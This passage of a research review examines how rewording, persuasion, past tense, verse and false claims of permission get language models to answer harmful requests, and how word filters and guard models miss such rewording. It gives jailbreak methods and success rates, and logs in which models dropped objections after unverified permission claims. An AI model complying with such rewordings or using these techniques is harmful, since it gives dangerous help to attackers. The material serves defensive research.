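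A developer who knows about the attack can therefore build the defence easily, but it can make the model refuse many harmless requests. The harmless requests in the test matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the test doesn't show how often the fine-tuned models would refuse ordinary questions about history, where over-refusal would probably be most common.

*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tests past-tense prompts on three image generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and a Google model, and reports an average success rate of 34%. The rate rose to 62% when refused prompts were resubmitted with increasing historical and archival detail. The abstract gives higher figures, of 67–100%. As in the earlier study, the future tense worked less well. The added detail changes more than the tense, however, because it gives the request a false scholarly purpose.

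### Persuasion

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) supplied such purposes deliberately in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical appeals, flattery, threats and misrepresentation, and trained a model to rewrite any request with any of them. They first tested the rewrites on GPT-3.5, using 42 harmful requests and 20 versions of each request for each technique. GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some types of harm. Threats did poorly, as they did in the study of tones.

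Their best-known result is a success rate of at least 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacker in that experiment could go through all 40 techniques ten times, for up to 400 prompts per request. With 400 independent attempts, a success rate of about one in 160 would be enough:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0063)^{400} \approx 92\%$$

The actual rate per prompt was surely higher than that, since GPT-4 reached 88% within three rounds, and Zeng and colleagues counted only answers with the highest score for harmfulness. But the 92% is the success rate of a very persistent attacker, and is weak evidence of how well one persuasive message works. By the same reasoning, the most impressive result in the study is that the attack failed on all 50 requests against two early Claude models, even after three rounds, or about 6,000 persuasive prompts per model.

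*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on newer models. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. Across 126,000 conversations, average compliance was 35.3% with the controls and 51.3% with the persuasive prompts.

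| Principle | Example of what the persuasive version added | Control (%) | Persuasive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related question first | 47 | 83 |
| Unity | The person asking is family, not a stranger | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof | Other students look for this too | 57 | 76 |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous scientist | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54 | 63 |
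| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble | 24 | 31 |

The design is strong because its matched controls separate the effect of the principle from that of the other words in the prompt. All seven principles raised compliance. Commitment raised it most, but it depends on an earlier exchange, and excluding commitment lowers the average rise from 16 points to about 12. *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the group's preliminary study, found that compliance rose from 33% to 72% on GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step. Part of that study used a milder request, asking the model to insult the user.

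Compliance also varies between the controls, by more than any principle changed it. The controls all concern the same substances, but compliance ranges from 19% to 57% depending on the scene around the question. Judging by the published examples, the control for commitment was the question with no scene, and it got 47%. Four of the seven persuasive prompts got less than that, including the one that used praise, although praise did raise compliance compared with the same prompt without it.

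In Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (July 2026), Lennart Meincke said that people can get past protections "with basic persuasion techniques". The experiment supports this for borderline requests. The team chose substances for which models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 16-point rise is not a good estimate of the effect on requests that models almost always refuse.

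### Scientific language

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (Ge, Kirtane and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that separate the effect of a scholarly register from the effect of the evidence it appears to carry. The researchers had a model summarise real social science papers in a way that presented stereotyping as beneficial. They then put the summary into the standing instructions of a target model, told that model the research had convinced it, and asked for biased replies in a conversation. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme).

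GPT-4o scored 0 without the summary and 1.71 with it, and GPT-4o mini scored 2.59. GPT-4o's score rose to 2.56 when the researchers used invented papers that carried the names of notable scholars and leading journals or conferences. The method failed on Claude and o1, which refused to write the summary.

Ge and colleagues then removed one feature of the summary at a time. Removing the authors' names or the places of publication made GPT-4o's replies less biased, while simplifying the language so that schoolchildren could follow it made them slightly more biased. The bias in GPT-4o's replies therefore came partly from the apparent authority of the sources. The scientific style did not add to it and may have reduced it. On GPT-4o mini, none of these changes made much difference.

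This test is narrow because it measures biased conversation rather than dangerous instructions, and it requires control of the standing instructions, which a chat user does not have. Still, it is a reason for caution about results for "academic" prompts in general, including the scholarly rewrites of Galisai and colleagues, which also gave the model something to analyse.

### What attackers actually write

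In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs from people using AI for hacking, fraud and spam. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks. Users said that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people to report flaws. One user wrote a general claim of permission into the model's saved memory so that it would apply to every later session.

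In one case, a user wanted to email tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user replied that the addresses belonged to former members of a site he had run. The model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection, even though other files in the project contradicted the claim.

The nearest thing to a paraphrase attack came from the operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus, who instructed their AI agents using neutral verbs instead of ones that openly described attacks. They also split the work so that no agent saw the whole operation, and the logs can't show which precaution mattered more.

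Models sometimes resisted. Several asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, though repeating the words "bug bounty" occasionally changed the response. Another stopped helping with a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after building most of it. After a refusal, one user switched to a model without safeguards, where no disguise was needed.

Talos does not report how many prompts succeeded or failed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed the logs by accident, so more careful attackers may be missing. A claim of permission is also unusually plausible in security work, because honest testers make the same claim about the same tasks, whereas nobody has an equally ordinary reason to ask for a nerve agent. Still, the logs suggest that attackers seeking help with computer crime have had little need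 to write their requests as poems.

### Style or a false reason?

One way to separate a change of style from a false reason is to ask whether the added words, if true, should change the model's answer. A model should be more willing to help test a server if the user owns it, but a user's anxiety doesn't make a request for a weapon any more acceptable.

By this test, a polite, angry or sad tone changes only the style of a request. So does simpler or more technical wording, or a change of tense that leaves the question otherwise the same. Claims of permission, expertise or research purpose add reasons, and so do citations to invented papers. Some cases fall in between because they can imply a reason without stating it. A fearful tone can imply that the user wants to prevent harm, and a past-tense question can imply an interest in history.

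Among changes that are almost purely stylistic, only the past tense has a large measured effect on a single attempt, and that measurement is from 2024. The evidence for an effect of tone is weak when each version is tried only once, and scientific register did not help the attacker in the one experiment that isolated it. Verse raised the attack success rate by 35 percentage points with one attempt per prompt, but it also hid explicit words, which a change of tone or tense need not do.

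The distinction affects the choice of defence. Panda and Rai propose style neutralisation, which rewrites the input in plain language before the model answers. That could remove an anxious tone, but a faithful rewrite of "I own this server" still says that the user owns the server. Deleting such claims would also delete the true ones, so honest security testers would lose help they should get. Establishing whether such a claim is true takes evidence from outside the conversation.

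## Why do word filters and guard models miss reworded content?

A word filter misses a reworded request because the request no longer contains the words on its list. A guard model is a language model and can often interpret a paraphrase or metaphor correctly, but its verdicts still depend heavily on particular words. The refusals that developers train into the answering model seem to have the same weakness.

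### How a lexical filter decides

AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a word filter that customers of Amazon's cloud service can apply to both prompts and answers. It blocks exact matches to items on a list, which can hold up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each. AWS suggests using it for profanity and competitors' names, where the customer wants to block the word itself.

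A word filter works less well when the problem is a text's meaning. Suppose a dry cleaner doesn't want its chatbot to give advice on treating stains at home, and lists "stain" and "red wine". The filter catches the plain question about the wool jumper, which contains both, and the panicked plea, which contains "red wine". It misses "How do I get a Merlot mark out of a wool jumper?" It also misses the poem, which has "claret" and "wine" but neither of the listed items. A human reader can work out the poem's request by combining the clues that claret is a red wine, that the wool "drank it in", and that the writer wants the wool to look as it did before. The filter can't combine clues because it checks for one listed item at a time.

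The same list also blocks harmless text. A customer who asks "How much do you charge to remove a stain?" gets no answer, although the dry cleaner wants that business. Adding words makes these errors more common. Listing "wine" would catch the poem, but would also block a question about a wine-coloured coat. The poem describes the stain by saying that the sleeve "wears evening like a skin", but listing "evening" would block anyone asking about evening opening hours. A list of 10,000 items could include many synonyms, but most of them have innocent uses, and a metaphor can be built from almost any word.

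### Do trained refusals depend on words too?

Sorokoletova and colleagues took 30 poems that had got unsafe answers from Qwen3-14B and paired each with a prose version that the model had refused. They removed poetic devices from the poems one at a time and added each device to the prose. The devices included alliteration, unusual syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form and figurative language. On average, changing one device changed the outcome for about 16% of prompts.

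Removing rhyme from the prompts turned five of the 30 unsafe answers into refusals, and adding it turned seven of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers. But those seven changes came from the wording rather than the rhyme itself, because the researchers had to replace explicit words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme.

They therefore tested vocabulary directly. Outcomes changed consistently when they moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems, but not when they used fairly neutral terms instead. No other single device had a consistent effect.

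This suggests that models learn something like a lexical filter from refusal training. However, the evidence comes from only one model and 30 pairs, so the 95% intervals for the two rhyme results are wide (7–34% and 12–41%). The paper gives no count for the vocabulary test. The devices are also hard to separate, since removing a rhyme usually changes the syntax, rhythm and word choice. The experiment also had no control in which the researchers reworded a prompt without changing any device, so five in 30 may be how often any edit changes this model's response.

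Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that unsafe answers come from accumulated stylistic oddities together with the loss of explicit words. In the example they print, the model kept giving harmful answers until they had removed nearly all the poetic devices. The next section covers their analysis of attention patterns, in which they look for the effect of those oddities inside the model.

A larger experiment in ordinary prose makes it less likely that rewording generally works because the model fails to understand the text, as may have happened with the poems. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had a language model write 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness: indirect, direct and blunt. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, had eight attempts at each version. It answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once, 71 of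 the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of them, two AI graders both rated at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original request. The softer wording therefore still conveyed most of the requests clearly enough for the model to give harmful help. Explicitness depends on more than vocabulary, since a request can name a dangerous thing and only hint at what the user wants to do with it, but both experiments suggest that a model is more likely to refuse when the harm is stated explicitly.

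### Keywords in guard models

A guard model learns from examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. If a word appears mostly under one label, the guard can learn to treat it as evidence for that label. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found such a pattern in the training data of WildGuard, an open-weight guard model, where safe prompts were often questions and harmful ones were more often commands.

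The researchers tested the effect with meaningless strings of words drawn at random from those most strongly associated with harmful examples. WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these strings as the number of words grew. Words typical of safe examples caused the opposite error. When the researchers added them to 683 harmful prompts, the number that NemoGuard let through rose from about 40 to as many as 135, while the number that WildGuard let through rose from about five to 20.

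*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that many guard models confidently classify the word "unsafe" on its own as unsafe, a bias that remains after their training. Guards that check answers can similarly learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that one widely used training set labels all 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts "unharmful", and that refusal wording can sway a guard's verdict on a harmful answer.

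Tasawong and colleagues tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which removed most of its meaning but kept the keywords, and had WildGuard score the result. They then subtracted part of that score from the original prompt's score. At full strength, discounting the harmful keywords raised precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, from 69% to 75%, but lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts that were flagged, from 94% to 86%. Discounting the safe keywords raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 65%. Keywords are often good evidence, so ignoring them makes a guard model get some prompts wrong that it would otherwise have judged correctly.

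### Label flips

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often a guard's verdict changes when a model's answer, rather than a user's prompt, is paraphrased. In one example, a guard gave the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the first counts as safe and the second as unsafe, which may well be because the second contains the word "unsafe".

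A change of verdict like this is a label flip. The label flip rate is

$$\text{LFR} = \frac{\text{answers with at least one paraphrase that changes the verdict}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language, then paraphrase the answers and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They tested six guard models and grouped the answers by original safety score.

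| Guard model | Flip rate, score below 0.25 (%) | Flip rate, score 0.25–0.75 (%) | Flip rate, score above 0.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 75 | 77 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 50 | 83 | 0.3 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36 | 49 | 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60 | 24 | 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53 | 51 | 0.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39 | 50 | 0.6 |

Flips in the middle group are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross the threshold. Those in the first column are more worrying, because guards often passed at least one paraphrase of an answer they had confidently rated unsafe. Answers confidently rated safe almost never flipped.

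These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the rate rises with the number of paraphrases tried for each answer. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few answers fell into the lowest group. Some paraphrases changed the meaning. One turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and LLaMA Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence is ordinary security advice, so a different score is reasonable.

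Some changed verdicts may also be noise. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) controlled for this when testing 19 guards that check an AI agent's actions. They reworded the user's request in English in six ways, and separately changed only its spaces. Changing the spaces altered 12.7% of the verdicts of one guard, gpt-oss-120b. For general-purpose models used as guards, the share of verdicts altered by rewording was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than the share altered by changing the spaces.

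That is reassuring about those guards, but it doesn't contradict the other results, because the guards were judging the agent's action, which stayed the same, and the request was only context. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts without seeing the request. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard had to judge, but had no comparable control for trivial edits.

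### Training a guard to give consistent verdicts

The remedy that Pinneri and Louizos propose needs no human labels. For each answer, they collect a set of paraphrases and have the guard score them all. They calculate one target score for the whole set, then train the guard to bring every score closer to it. If the scores are $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the target is $\hat p$, training minimises the average distance

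$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

The choice of training target affects which answers a guard learns to pass. Suppose five paraphrases of an answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.55, so a guard trained towards the mean would learn to pass all five, including the three it originally flagged. The median, 0.40, is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it still does not reflect which error is more dangerous.

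In the experiments, training with either target lowered average accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers with human safety labels. The mean target tended to raise scores, and for some guards it left no answers in the confidently unsafe group. Consistency alone doesn't make a guard useful, since one that passes every answer is perfectly consistent.

The skew-aware target depends on the shape of the scores. The method first converts each score to log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It then measures skew from the quartiles:

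$$\frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

A clearly positive skew means a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, and the method sets the target at the 25th percentile. In the example, the skew is about 0.7 and the target is 0.30, so the guard learns to flag all five paraphrases. If a few paraphrases scored much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

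This rule assumes that the larger cluster of scores is right, which the method cannot check without labels. If a guard wrongly passes most versions of a harmful answer, training will teach it to pass the rest.

Accuracy on BeaverTails nevertheless rose for five of the six guards, by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points, and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth. ShieldGemma became more consistent but still got only 49% of the labels right.

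In the main result, the average flip rate across the three groups fell by about 58%, from 36% to 15%. But this average can fall without any change in the verdicts. Temperature scaling, a standard way to adjust a model's confidence, divides the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 3, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.39, which moves the answer into the middle group but leaves the verdict as "unsafe". Pinneri and Louizos found that this rescaling alone cut the average from 36% to 21%.

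Splitting the answers at the threshold of 0.5 avoids this problem, and the first two columns of results below use that split. The last column covers answers that scored at least 0.75 before the researchers restyled them as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama or pirate talk, none of which training had included. Each cell gives the flip rate before and after training.

| Guard model | Unsafe answers (%) | Safe answers (%) | Safe answers, unseen styles (%) |
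|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 79 → 37 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 13 → 17 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 59 → 50 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 6 → 10 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67 → 47 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 49 → 30 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80 → 65 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 19 → 27 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64 → 34 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 12 → 10 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59 → 36 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 10 → 4 |

On this measure, the average flip rate for unsafe answers fell from 68% to 45%, so the guards still passed at least one paraphrase of nearly half of these answers. Flips among safe answers, which are false alarms, became more common for five of the six guards on ordinary paraphrases and for three on the unseen styles. After training, Granite Guardian 8B flagged at least one restyled version of 27% of the answers it had confidently passed. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guards on the unseen styles, so the training made the guards more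 cautious as well as more consistent.

### When the request is reworded

An attacker controls the wording of a prompt directly, so guards that check prompts have a harder task. Karne ran four such guards on the 647 requests, with each guard's threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary user prompts. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. The last column counts how many of these got past the guard in a version that Gemma answered.

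| Guard model | Flagged, indirect (%) | Flagged, direct (%) | Flagged, blunt (%) | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 15 | 77 | 94 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40 | 89 | 99 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59 | 74 | 76 | 153 |

The guards were worst at catching the versions that the model was most likely to answer, although developers add guards hoping to catch what refusal training misses. A test with only blunt requests would not reveal this, because LLaMA Guard 3 flags 94% of them. With thresholds low enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, the guards still let through more than a third of the 344 requests on average.

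Karne tested whether bluntness itself affects the verdict by changing Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text alone. Adding the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect versions of a request to indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. This is one intervention on one guard, and it doesn't rule out other causes.

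Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on labelled requests and tested it on different ones. In the table, recall is the share of 105 indirect harmful requests that the guard flagged. Gemma had answered all 105. The last column gives results for harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

| Training examples | Recall (%) | Harmless indirect prompts flagged (%) | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged (%) |
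|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 14 |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98 | 16 | 11 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89 | 1.1 | 9 |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88 | 1.1 | 5 |

The training data for all the retrained versions also included harmless examples, but in the second and third rows these were ordinary prompts without rewording. In the third row, indirect wording appeared mostly with the label "unsafe", and the guard began to flag indirect wording in general. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of those false alarms. The last recipe also penalised the guard for changing its scores on harmless text, so the added examples may not explain all of the improvement in the last column.

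Adding harmless examples can also make a guard miss more harmful requests. When Karne combined the harmful requests in their original wording with 1,350 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, recall fell to 4%. Those harmless prompts were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

The benefits carried over only partly to other kinds of rewording. The original guard caught 8% of the harmful requests in a separate benchmark of persuasive rewrites. Training on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels raised this to 36%. The final recipe caught only 23%, though it wrongly flagged fewer requests for alarming words.

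## What changes inside the model when the style changes?

Verse changes a model's attention patterns so much that a probe can almost always recognise a poem from them. The same patterns poorly predict whether the model will give an unsafe answer, so they don't explain why poems get past refusals. A better candidate explanation, from studies of activations, is that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. But those studies tested role play and other jailbreaks, not verse.

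### From 8 million attention weights to 72 features

Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, and each head assigns its own weights. Qwen3-14B has 40 heads in each of its 40 layers. While it writes 50 tokens in answer to a 100-token prompt, it assigns

$$50 \times 40 \times 40 \times 100 = 8{,}000{,}000$$

weights to the prompt alone. A longer prompt gets more of them, so nobody can compare a poem with its prose original weight by weight.

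Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the model's attention to 2,397 harmful prompts, about half of them in verse, during the first 50 tokens of each answer. They then reduced the attention weights for each prompt to the same 72 measures.

| | Original number | Reduced to | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 40 per layer | 1 | Keep the highest weight from any head |
| Answer tokens | 50 | 3 phases (the first 17, the next 17, the last 16) | Average |
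| Layers, numbered from 0 | 40 | 4 groups (0, 1–4, 5–6, 7–39) | Average |
| Prompt tokens | Varies | 6 kinds | Average |

The six kinds of token are figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation. Three language models labelled the figurative language, harmful requests and technical terms, and fixed rules labelled the rest. A token can have more than one label, since a metaphor may state the harmful request. A clustering method grouped layers with similar attention patterns, and the groups were the same for verse and prose.

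Three phases, four layer groups and six kinds of token give 72 combinations, and each is one feature. If $a_{t,l,h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ assigns to prompt position $i$ at answer token $t$, the feature for phase $p$, layer group $c$ and kind of token $g$ is

$$f_{p,c,g} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in p,\; l \in c,\; i \in g} \; \max_h \, a_{t,l,h,i}$$

For the poem about the wine stain, one feature would be the average attention from layers 5 and 6 to figurative words, such as those in "wears evening like a skin", during the first 17 tokens of the answer. A high value would mean that those layers drew heavily on the metaphors as the answer began, but it would not show what information they took from them.

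### What the probes found

Sorokoletova and colleagues trained one linear probe to tell verse from prose and two more, one for each format, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They kept the verse and prose versions of each request on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the format probe was never tested on one version after training on the other.

| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner label (%) |
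|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose? | 98.5 | 50 |
| Safe or unsafe answer to prose? | 67.3 | 50 |
| Safe or unsafe answer to verse? | 65.8 | 53 |

The format probe got only about 36 of the 2,397 prompts wrong. The safety probes did only slightly better than guessing. Two more flexible types of classifier did about as well as the linear probes, so the linear probes probably didn't miss a more complicated pattern in the same 72 features.

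Attention to punctuation and function words was the strongest sign of prose, while attention to figurative language in layers 5 and 6, early in the answer, was a sign of verse. The safety probes relied most on attention to the harmful request. Some of their other clues reversed between formats, such as attention to figurative language, which predicted a safe answer for verse and an unsafe one for prose. The probes were weak, though, so the individual clues may not mean much.

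Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model processes poems in a distinct way that is "largely independent of harmful-content detection". On this reading, the model recognises a poem, but its harm detection runs separately and often fails.

### Does style processing run apart from harm detection?

The experiment can't support that conclusion because every prompt in it was harmful. Testing whether a model detects harm requires comparing how it responds to harmful and harmless requests. The safety probes predicted whether the model complied, so they could have done just as badly if the model had registered the harm in all 2,397 prompts and refused only some of them, or if it had registered no harm in any of the poems.

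The 72 features may also explain the safety probes' low accuracy. By the 50th token of an answer, a reader can usually see whether the model is refusing, so the model must represent the outcome somewhere by then, but the features lose most of that information. This is plausible because one of the four layer groups averages 33 layers, and taking the maximum over heads discards all but one head at each position. A few heads can strongly affect whether a model complies. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*) replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with outputs from a prompt that lacked the role-play scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points.

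The format probe has the opposite problem, because the features make its task too easy. One kind of token is figurative language, which is common in the poems but may be absent from a blunt prose request. Line breaks count as punctuation, and poems have many of them.

Prompt length also distinguishes the two formats. An attention head's weights at each step add up to 1, so if a head spread all its weight over a 50-token prose prompt, each token would get 0.02 on average. The poems are on average 3.3 times as long, and each token in a 165-token prompt would get about 0.006. Taking the maximum over 40 heads changes the exact figures, but tokens in long prompts should still tend to score lower. This may be why attention to punctuation and function words, which both formats contain, was a sign of prose. The paper does not report how well a probe would do using prompt length alone, but it might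 do very well.

The model probably processes poems and prose differently, because the texts are so different. But the 98.5% figure is weak evidence of a special mode of processing for verse, and it is no evidence that such a mode causes unsafe answers.

Researchers have also long disagreed about whether attention explains a model's behaviour at all. As Sorokoletova and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that it does not. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with another measure of each word's importance, and that very different weights could produce identical predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that attention does provide some explanation if the alternative weights have to be realistic. In their paper on tales, Bisconti and colleagues proposed the attention study but acknowledged that attention patterns can mislead.

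An attention weight shows how much a head draws on an earlier position, but not what the vector at that position contains. Between attention steps, each layer also transforms each position's vector separately, and the 72 features don't capture this. Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that much of the computation relevant to safety happens outside attention.

### Attention slipping

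A second finding about attention concerns the harmful words themselves. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention a harmful request loses when an attacker adds text around it. Their attention rate is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the added text}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}$$

If the request gets 0.5 of a head's attention on its own and 0.15 with the added text, the rate is 0.3.

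Hu and colleagues ran an automated search for a 60-token jailbreak suffix, using 100 harmful requests and four open-weight models. Over the search, the median rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 on Gemma 2 9B, and the rate also fell on the other three models. Hu and colleagues measured this decline over the course of the search, always at the point where the model was about to produce its first token, although Sorokoletova and colleagues describe it as a decline during the answer.

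Any added text will take some attention from the request. To test whether length alone explained the effect, Hu and colleagues took finished attacks of three types and replaced some or all of the added tokens with the letter x. The more of the real attack they left in place, the less attention the request got and the more often the attack succeeded. Length alone therefore doesn't account for the decline in attention, although a row of x's may attract less attention than real text of any kind.

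Hu and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect by rescaling attention so that it concentrated on fewer tokens of the prompt. In a set of attacks that had all succeeded before, the average success rate fell to 51%. This suggests that lost attention causes the failure, but they note that the rescaling may sometimes concentrate attention on the attacker's added text instead, so that the answer no longer deals with the harmful request.

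Cutting particular connections is a cleaner test. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) took 1,000 successful attacks with gibberish suffixes and blocked attention to the suffix from one part of the text at a time. Blocking it from the markers between the user's message and the answer, a handful of tokens that the software adds to every prompt, consistently produced a refusal, while blocking it from other parts did so only occasionally. These markers are also important in the research on activations.

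Attention slipping is hard to apply to verse. In all these attacks, the attacker leaves the harmful request intact and adds something next to it, whereas a poem rewrites the request itself. If the explicit words are gone, the model's attention to them can't fall. A researcher could instead measure attention to whichever lines express the request. The 72 features include a rough version of this measure, and it was the most informative feature for the safety probes, but those probes were right only about two times in three.

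### The refusal direction

Activations are a more direct place to look for a harm signal, because they hold the information that attention moves around. Much of this research starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

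$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. To remove it from an activation vector $h$, they scaled $r$ to length 1, which gives $\hat r$, and computed

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

If $\hat r = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. The operation removes the part of $h$ that lies along $\hat r$ and leaves the rest unchanged. A vector in a real model has thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction leaves nearly all of it intact.

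The chat models in the study refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and position, the models largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the activations changed the behaviour. It also suggests a simple account of jailbreaks, in which any prompt that lowers the component along this one direction will get an answer.

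Later work complicates this account. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request is unsafe or because the model lacks an ability. But steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal.

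A direction may also pick up style. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, an exploratory forum post, describes a test on nine small models with 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had an instruction and a statement about something harmful, and a matching pair about something harmless. Grammatical form accounted for far more of the variation along the author's refusal direction than harmfulness did. This is weak evidence about Arditi and colleagues' direction, because the author derived theirs from stock phrases of refusal and agreement. The author also averaged activations over each whole sentence, which favoured form, because switching from an instruction to a statement changed most of the sentence while switching from harmless to harmful changed only a word or so. Varying form and content separately is still a good idea, and the attention study of verse did not do it.

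### How can a model register harm and still comply?

Models normally refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so Arditi and colleagues' subtraction can't separate a harm signal from a refusal signal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

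Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refuse far less when the markers that follow the user's instruction are missing, so they examined activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers. When a model accepted a harmful instruction, the activations at the first position resembled those for other harmful instructions, but at the second they resembled those for other accepted instructions. So the first position mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the second mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

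This illustrates how a model can register harm and still comply. By the end of the request, the activations contain a harm signal. The model begins its answer from the markers that follow the request, so attention has to carry the signal there, along with everything else that affects the answer, such as a persona, a requested format or a story. Later layers then have to turn the signal into a refusal. If other information outweighs it, or if those layers don't respond to it in this context, the model starts answering as it would any other request. A probe can still detect the harm signal, even though it hasn't affected the model's behaviour.

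Zhao and colleagues checked that the two signals differ in meaning by adding a question to harmless instructions. The question asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model could answer only "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

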